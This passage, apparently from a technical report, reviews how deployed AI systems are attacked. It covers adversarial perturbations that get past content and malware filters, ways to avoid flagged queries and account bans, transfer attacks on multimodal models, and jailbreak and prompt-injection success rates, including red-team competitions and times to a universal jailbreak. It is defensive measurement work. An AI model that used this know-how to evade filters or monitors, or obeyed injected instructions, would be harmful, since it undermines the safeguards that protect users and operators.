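Pictures that look right reportedly have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 20 to 40 decibels. No perturbation within ε = 0.05 can push the PSNR below 26 decibels. Brightening a picture by 30% of the full scale gives about 10.5 decibels, if no pixel reaches pure white. Anyone would notice that change, but people could still recognise the picture, which may be enough for someone posting banned content. The 2019 result is therefore a serious finding about content filters, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy at a small ε.

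The test also avoided some of the obstacles that Wu and colleagues describe. Li, Ji and colleagues sent PNG files, which preserve every pixel value, because they found that JPEG weakened their attacks. Their pictures were 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, so the services may have resized them little or not at all.

Attacks that changed only chosen pixels or parts of the picture had much more varied results. Three such attacks succeeded on 12%, 19% and 36% of pictures against Alibaba's pornography detector, but on 88%, 100% and 91% against Baidu's violence detector. Some of the figures come from few pictures, because the researchers tested each detector only on those it had already labelled correctly. That left 32 of 100 violent pictures for Baidu and 30 for Google.

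*Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) surveys several earlier attacks on commercial services. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported success rates of 96% on Amazon Machine Learning and 89% on Google's Prediction service, but the targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had trained on those platforms with public data. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained itself. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) tested commercial classifiers with noise, rotation and colour removal. Nobody can repeat these tests on the same models, because Google has closed its Prediction service and outsiders cannot tell which model a company ran behind an interface years ago.

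### The cost of a flagged query

Request fees are a poor measure of cost when the service exists to catch the pictures that the attacker is sending. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries separately. These are queries that the target classifies as bad content, and each one can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Their cost formula is

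$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional cost of a flagged one.

They counted both kinds of query for two decision-based attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, treating each picture's original label as the bad label the attack had to avoid. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a perturbation of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The fee is $1 per 1,000 requests. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the service closes an account after ten flags.

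| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Request fees | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | $3.59 | 179 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | 25 |

If a new account cost $1, another invented figure, accounts would cost 50 times as much as requests for HopSkipJump and about 76 times as much for RayS. RayS needs 91% fewer queries than HopSkipJump but only 86% fewer accounts, because the classifier flags three quarters of its queries and only half of HopSkipJump's. An attack that needs fewer queries can therefore be a worse choice on a service that bans users.

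It is hard to measure how much real penalties hurt an attacker, but some companies publish their rules. In 2023, Meta's policy was to stop a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. A user could also put 1,000 pictures in one Facebook album. From rules like these, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query hurts an attacker between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

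They also designed attacks that cause fewer flags and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. The original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median perturbation of 32/255. Their version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. It uses 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags, so it is cheaper if a flag costs the attacker about as much as a query. Under Meta's limit of seven violations per account, it would use up 12 accounts instead of 25. The account figures are hypothetical, because the detector belongs to another company, which sells it for checking pictures and doesn't punish customers for sending bad ones.

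The perturbations were noticeable. RayS got them down to 8/255 on the ResNet-50 with 244 flags, but only to 32/255 on the commercial detector with 172. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because pixel values must be whole numbers. The standard RayS code measures distances to within 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, but an uploaded picture can't record a change smaller than a whole level. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' view that laboratory results overstate what attackers can do through an interface.

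Avoiding flags is much more expensive in the Euclidean norm. The best flag-avoiding version of HopSkipJump reduced the median number of flags from 953 to about 610, but raised unflagged queries from about 800 to more than a million. This saves money only if a flag costs at least about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query, a ratio near the middle of the estimated range. Request fees for a single picture would also exceed $1,100.

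Transfer attacks do better under the formula when the attacker doesn't care which picture gets through. The momentum attack needed roughly 11 uploads per success against Swin-L. About ten of those would be flagged, which would use up one account under the ten-flag rule.

### Transfer attacks on commercial multimodal models

Many companies now sell multimodal models instead of plain classifiers. These models take images and text and answer in text. Their interfaces don't return label scores, so researchers mostly test them with transfer attacks. The attacker usually perturbs one image until openly available image encoders represent it similarly to a second image that the attacker has chosen. The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the second image instead of the first.

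*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (March 2025) introduced an attack of this kind called M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a stronger version, M-Attack-V2. A revision of that paper tests it on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The table shows success rates on 100 image pairs at ε = 16/255.

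| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

M-Attack's success on OpenAI's models fell from over 90% to 40% in about 18 months, but the improved attack with extra surrogates recovered more than half of that loss. The comparison over time is rough because the judges differed. GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged the later results, did not exist in March 2025.

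The measured success rate depends partly on the judge. M-Attack-V2's 60% on GPT-6 Astra is the share of descriptions that the judging model scored as similar enough to the second picture. Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions against keywords written by people. Of the descriptions, 20% contained every keyword and 69% contained at least a quarter of them.

The budget of 16/255 is four times the budget used in most of the ImageNet tests earlier in this report. At ε = 4/255, every transfer attack Zhao and colleagues tried remained weak against both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

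*On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) also found that newer models were harder to fool. It tested an older attack called SGA on 1,000 pairs of pictures and captions and asked each model whether the two matched. The attack succeeded on 69% of pairs against both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but on 33% against GPT-5 Nano and 47% against GPT-5 Mini.

The newer models may be more robust, or they may resemble the surrogates less. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (April 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, an open image encoder often used as a surrogate, but only 39% to 52% of the time on three other encoders. In the same study, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 13–16% with one surrogate to 41% with two, but two more surrogates added only four points. The paper describes all these values as rounded and preliminary. If the GPT-6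 models are resistant because their encoder is unusual, they could lose that resistance when someone publishes a similar one, much as Swin-L became easier to attack once robust surrogates were public.

Other recent measurements mostly concern older targets:

- Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, published in October, report success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they queried the target while preparing the attack. Without those queries, the rate was still up to 93%.
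- *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), from August, reports averages of 66% and 75%, depending on the question format, on Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. The attack only had to stop the model from naming the right object. Claude 3.5 was both a target and the judge of the open answers.
- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), from February, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. It found direct transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones, and therefore combined several surrogates and varied the input.

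The small gap between 97% and 93% fits Brau and colleagues' finding that queries to the target add little to a good transfer attack. But both figures are best cases, so the average benefit of querying could be larger.

Published success rates for transfer attacks on GPT-4o range from 13% to over 90%. The studies used different surrogates and tasks, such as making a shopping agent pick the wrong product or making a model write the wrong caption, so an operator can't treat any of these figures as GPT-4o's robust accuracy. The results do show that transfer attacks have succeeded against commercial models with hidden scores, weights and architecture when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

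### A malware filter inside Gmail

Security services face attackers with money at stake, but outsiders can rarely test them. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) had permission to test Gmail for *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They targeted Magika, a small neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that is unlikely to recognise the threat.

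Gmail was using the same weights that Google had published for Magika, its file-type model, so anyone could run a white-box attack on part of a live service. Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common types by changing at most 13 bytes per file, and the files still worked. In one end-to-end test, they successfully sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. The PDF also had to get past other checks, so the 90% is not the share of malware that would get through Gmail.

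They then measured what would happen if Google kept the weights secret. Against a copy of the model trained with different random numbers, an attack computed on another copy succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% for the white-box attack. The protection from secrecy shrank quickly as the attacker trained more copies, and with enough of them the attack succeeded almost as often as the white-box attack.

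Google has since deployed a stronger defence that Nasr and colleagues developed. In their own evaluation, a well-resourced transfer attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. This is a large improvement, but malware doesn't have to resemble the original file, so its author can change more than 50 bytes as long as it still runs. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number of bytes mainly to compare defences. Their evaluation of the new defence covered transfer attacks, so it doesn't show how long the defence would hold against someone who learned from repeated queries to Gmail.

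### What attackers actually do

Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which a real attacker has used gradients to harm a production system. The usual explanation is that easier methods work. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter can change the picture's contrast or try random variations until one passes, and the 2019 tests suggest that this often succeeds.

Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors from universities and industry made the same argument in a 2022 position paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They present three case studies from practice and conclude that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems. In one case, they examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found crude visual changes, such as blurred or cropped logos, instead of the computed perturbations a researcher might have expected.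 They argue that this is why companies have given adversarial examples low priority, and that researchers should describe attackers in terms of costs.

In 2019, Kan Yuan and colleagues searched about four million social media pictures and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past filters. People could easily see the distortions. The advertisers didn't need to keep the perturbation size, ε, small because customers only had to recognise the content.

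Fraudsters have also defeated face recognition without using perturbations of this kind. In 2021, Chinese prosecutors described a group that deceived a government identity check with manipulated photographs and used the resulting accounts to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. A model with perfect robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 might have accepted the same photographs, because they were not slight alterations of a correctly classified input.

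These cases are useful for setting priorities, but they can't show how often attackers compute adversarial examples. When an attack on a filter succeeds, the filter normally records only an acceptable picture or a harmless file. The operator finds out if someone complains or reviews the item by hand, and even then has little reason to publish the failure. Many companies may not be looking for these attacks. When Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

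Detected attacks are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 banned pictures get past a filter, 90 with visible distortions and 10 with computed perturbations too small to notice. If reviewers recognise half of the distorted pictures as attacks but none of the others, the company will record 45 attacks, all using visible distortions. Yuan and colleagues' search has a similar limitation because they looked for pictures that people would recognise as altered.

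An operator who logs queries could later search the logs for query-based attacks, even if no defence was running at the time. But the search would miss a transfer attack that worked on the first attempt.

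## Repeated attempts against deployed language models

A language model such as Claude or GPT takes text, and often pictures or files, and writes an answer. People attack these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. A prompt injection is an attack on the user of an agent, which is a language model that reads email, runs code or uses websites for someone. The attacker places an instruction in something the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent obeys it as if it came from the user.

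Much of the framework for image classifiers carries over. The attacker can send inputs to the target and see what happens, so robustness again depends on a budget, which now counts attempts instead of queries. Attacks also transfer between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. It consists of 1,130 prompt injections that worked on many different models, and developers can run them against each new one. (Transferred image perturbations work on some commercial models too.)

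An adversarial image must stay within a distance ε of an original image, so robustness can be measured as accuracy at a given ε. Language models have no equivalent measure, because a prompt has no original to stay close to and researchers have not agreed on a limit to what the attacker may write. For closed models, outsiders also lack white-box results, which they could use to estimate how much further the attack success rate could rise.

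Success is also harder to define than it is for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because a harmful answer can be vague, partly false, or too technical for the person who asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that a model may comply with a request without posing a risk, because the answer could be inaccurate or too advanced for a novice. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily other people could find them.

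The target also includes safety classifiers, which are separate models that developers use to check the language model's inputs or outputs and block those that look harmful. A developer can change a classifier without retraining the language model, so a test result applies to one configuration on one date.

### At least one success in k attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

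$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula uses the p of a single request, but tests usually report an average over many requests. The table shows the share of requests broken within k attempts for three hypothetical sets of requests, each with an average p of 1%.

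| Requests | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| One in ten has p = 10%, the rest have p = 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these sets. If attempts are independent, putting the average p into the formula gives the highest possible result, because any variation in p between requests concentrates the successes on fewer requests, and repeated successes on the same request count only once.

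Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts, which can raise the overall chance of success above the formula's value. Repeatedly sending near-copies of a failed attempt adds less per attempt than the formula assumes.

### Developers' results by number of attempts

Few developers report attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic did so for prompt injection. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta did not report how success rates grew with repeated attempts. Claude models make up most of the table below because Anthropic publishes these figures, not because the models are unusually weak.

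The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 result from VentureBeat, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect what an agent's tools return before the agent acts on it. The formula column uses the average success rate per attempt.

| Model | Released | Test | Added safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
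|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | tool use | none reported | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | tool use | none reported | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | computer use | none | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | computer use | none | 7.14% | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | coding | none | 7.03% | 200 | 100% | 57.5% |
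| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | coding | probes | 2.09% | 200 | 99% | 37.5% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | computer use | none | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | coding | none | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | coding | probes | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | browser | none | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1,130 stored attacks | none | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
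| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 1,130 stored attacks | as offered to the public | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

In the computer-use, coding and browser tests, the observed figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It is lower than the formula's value in every row, as expected if scenarios differ in difficulty. The clearest case is Opus 5's computer-use result, where the attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario succeeded.

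Opus 4.5's results fit a similar mixture. If 63% of cases had p = 7.5% and the other 37% had p = 0, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly the published figures. But the 37% could still be vulnerable. If each of them had p = 0.02%, success would rise only to 63.7% at 100 attempts but would reach 95% at 10,000. No test in the table has enough attempts to distinguish a very small p from zero.

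### Newer models and newer attackers

Opus 5 came out two months after Opus 4.8 and did much better on every prompt injection test in its system card, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In coding tests without probes, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 12, from 7.03% to 0.56%, but the attacker still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, down from 23. The number of broken scenarios matters more to someone facing an attacker with 200 attempts.

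The coding comparison may also be biased in favour of the newer model. The automated attacker was trained on the same 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models, then tested on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, it faced an attacker trained against it, while Opus 5 faced a transfer attack. Anthropic gives a similar caveat for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the benchmark of stored attacks, because participants wrote those attacks while attacking that model directly.

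Attackers also improve between tests. In February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In July, Gray Swan's attacker broke 57.5% of coding scenarios on the newer Opus 4.8. The later model may have been much less robust in this setting, but it seems more likely that the test had become harder, since Gray Swan designed its attacker to keep improving. If so, the February result applies only to the attacker used that month.

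Stored attacks can also go out of date as newer models become able to resist them. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. A high score on known attacks is weak evidence of robustness to new ones. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The attacker moves second* that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

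Probes usually helped, but they did not always reduce the number of scenarios broken. With Opus 5, they cut the number of coding scenarios broken from 13 to 4. With Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the share of computer-use scenarios broken from 78.6% to 57.1%. With Opus 4.8 in computer use, probes lowered the success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker broke 8 of the 14 scenarios with probes and 7 without. That one-scenario difference is probably chance, so in this case the probes made little measurable difference to whether an attacker who kept trying eventually succeeded.

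The strongest result came from a browser test that combined probes with a second classifier, which blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded on Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. If the scenarios are a fair sample of a larger set, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of that set, at 95% confidence. With the same safeguards, attacks succeeded on the older Opus 4.8 in one of the 129 scenarios, compared with 11 on Opus 5 without safeguards.

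Success rates for the 1,130 stored attacks differed more between developers than between recent Claude models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and between 20.0% and 43.9% against the three versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but without its added safeguards.

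Gray Swan now publishes its own tracker, also with 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%), with Claude models close behind, and most often against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Choosing a different model can therefore change the risk far more than the safeguards in the table did.

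A new release may not improve in every respect. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the model was in some circumstances more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

### Public competitions

The hundreds of people in a competition bring more varied ideas than automated attackers, which repeat what they have learned. Gray Swan ran a competition in which participants tried to make agents take a harmful action without any sign of it in the final answer to the user. It covered 13 leading models and 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use.

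| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Attempts | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Lowest success rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Scenarios covered by attacks that transferred widely | 21 of 41 |

Participants made an average of 586 attempts each and succeeded against every model, about once in 200 attempts on the most robust and once in 12 on the least robust. Some successful approaches also worked across several families of models. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a weak model, where attempts succeed more often, and then need only a few attempts on a strong one, rather than the 200 or so that its success rate suggests.

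Measured success rates depend on who is attacking and how success is defined. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the same competition but on 4.7% in the tool-use benchmark, and neither figure is its true p. The benchmark used attacks described as very strong, while the competition counted every submission, including first tries by beginners. The competition also defined success more strictly, requiring the attack to stay hidden from the user.

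*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition that also found widespread policy violations among leading agents, and concludes that existing defences had fundamental weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute helped to run the competition and used the data to check whether more capable models were harder to attack, finding that they were, but only slightly. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so operators have little reason to expect the next model to be safer simply because it is more capable.

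Anthropic has also paid participants in live bug bounties to attack its latest models with prompt injections. These bounties are closer to real attacks than stored attacks are, because people can adapt to the model's responses. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the system card came out, so the card's results come from automated attackers, stored attacks and professional testers.

### How long experts need

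The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. To count, the jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Measuring time avoids having to define a single attempt, and it reflects the benefit of safeguards that slow attackers down without stopping them.

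The institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. Its experts took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. They could use a publicly known attack on the first system but needed a new one for the second. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

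Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave further examples of how uneven the improvement was.

| Comparison | Longer time | Shorter time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, two kinds of request | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

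The model in the second row is well protected against some requests and hardly protected against others. Davies attributes the gains to targeted work by developers, such as extra classifiers for biological misuse, rather than to models becoming more capable. The institute found much less progress for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer cannot patch copies that people already have.

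Davies acknowledges that expert time is a rough measure. It depends on the experts' skill, which has improved over two years of attacking models. If they doubled their speed between the two tests, the second system was about 80 times as hard to break as the first, not 40. A novice would probably need far longer to break either system.

Each time is also a single measurement, and the time an attack takes varies by chance. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, one success after 7 hours would be consistent with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours, at 95% confidence. A large increase between the two systems is still plausible, especially since the known attack was no longer enough, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

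Results from 2026 are hard to compare with the earlier series because they concern other kinds of misuse or come from other testers. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

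Outside testers had less success with Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, with an approach that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none with 150 attempts per task. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category, but said it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

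The testers stopped before they found a universal jailbreak, so these 100 hours don't measure the time to failure. The result suggests that Opus 5 is harder to break than the systems broken in six or seven hours, but the testers, tasks and standards of success all differed. Anthropic also hired the testers and chose the tasks.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), an independent comparison, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed. The cost of breaking a model varied by a factor of more than 100, so if $14,000 is the top of the range, the cheapest model to break cost less than about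 $140.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems hard to reconcile with the universal jailbreaks that the institute's experts developed within hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200. But the institute tested pre-launch versions, and OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by the time the model was public. The institute's experts may also be more skilled than the attackers FAR.AI used. For operators, the institute's result is more useful for judging whether skilled people can break a system, while FAR.AI's comparison is more useful for choosing between models.

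### More time, closed accounts and patches

All of these tests stop after a fixed amount of effort. Gray Swan's automated attacker stopped after 150 attempts per task, and Anthropic's automated test of its cyber safeguards allows 400 calls to the model. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would fail all 150 attempts 86% of the time, but would succeed within 3,000 attempts 95% of the time. A motivated attacker can work for months, and thousands of people can try at once and share what they find. Image defences usually looked sound until researchers spent a few weeks on them. The median time from publication to a re-test that broke the defence was four months, and a language model's safeguards may receive that kind of attention only after release.

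In other respects the tests favour the attacker. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because its attackers practise on the same scenarios used to score them and can try many times without consequences. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's deployment, and each failure makes detection more likely. If a service closed an account after ten blocked attempts, 200 failed attempts would use up 20 accounts. None of the success rates in the system-card table reflect the risk of detection or the loss of accounts.

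Closing accounts works better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. A jailbreaker needs an account, but someone who plants an instruction on a public web page does not, because other people's agents visit the page. Each visit is another attempt that takes the attacker no extra effort. If 100,000 agents read a page whose instruction worked 0.2% of the time, 200 would follow it. The 0.2% is Opus 5's average over many stored attacks, and a particular page could work much more often or never. The operator can still block the page once someone notices it.

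Patches make a success rate difficult to interpret because the target changes during or after the test. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts on one request, and each of the first 100 has a 2% chance of success. The developer then installs a patch that lowers the chance to 0.1% per attempt. The probability of at least one success is 88%. An attacker who makes all 200 attempts after the patch has a probability of only 18%. Although 88% is correct for the test, it greatly overstates the risk to the patched service.

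However, installing a patch does not guarantee that it works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks reported before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A patch that blocks one known attack may leave p almost unchanged for an attacker who looks for another.
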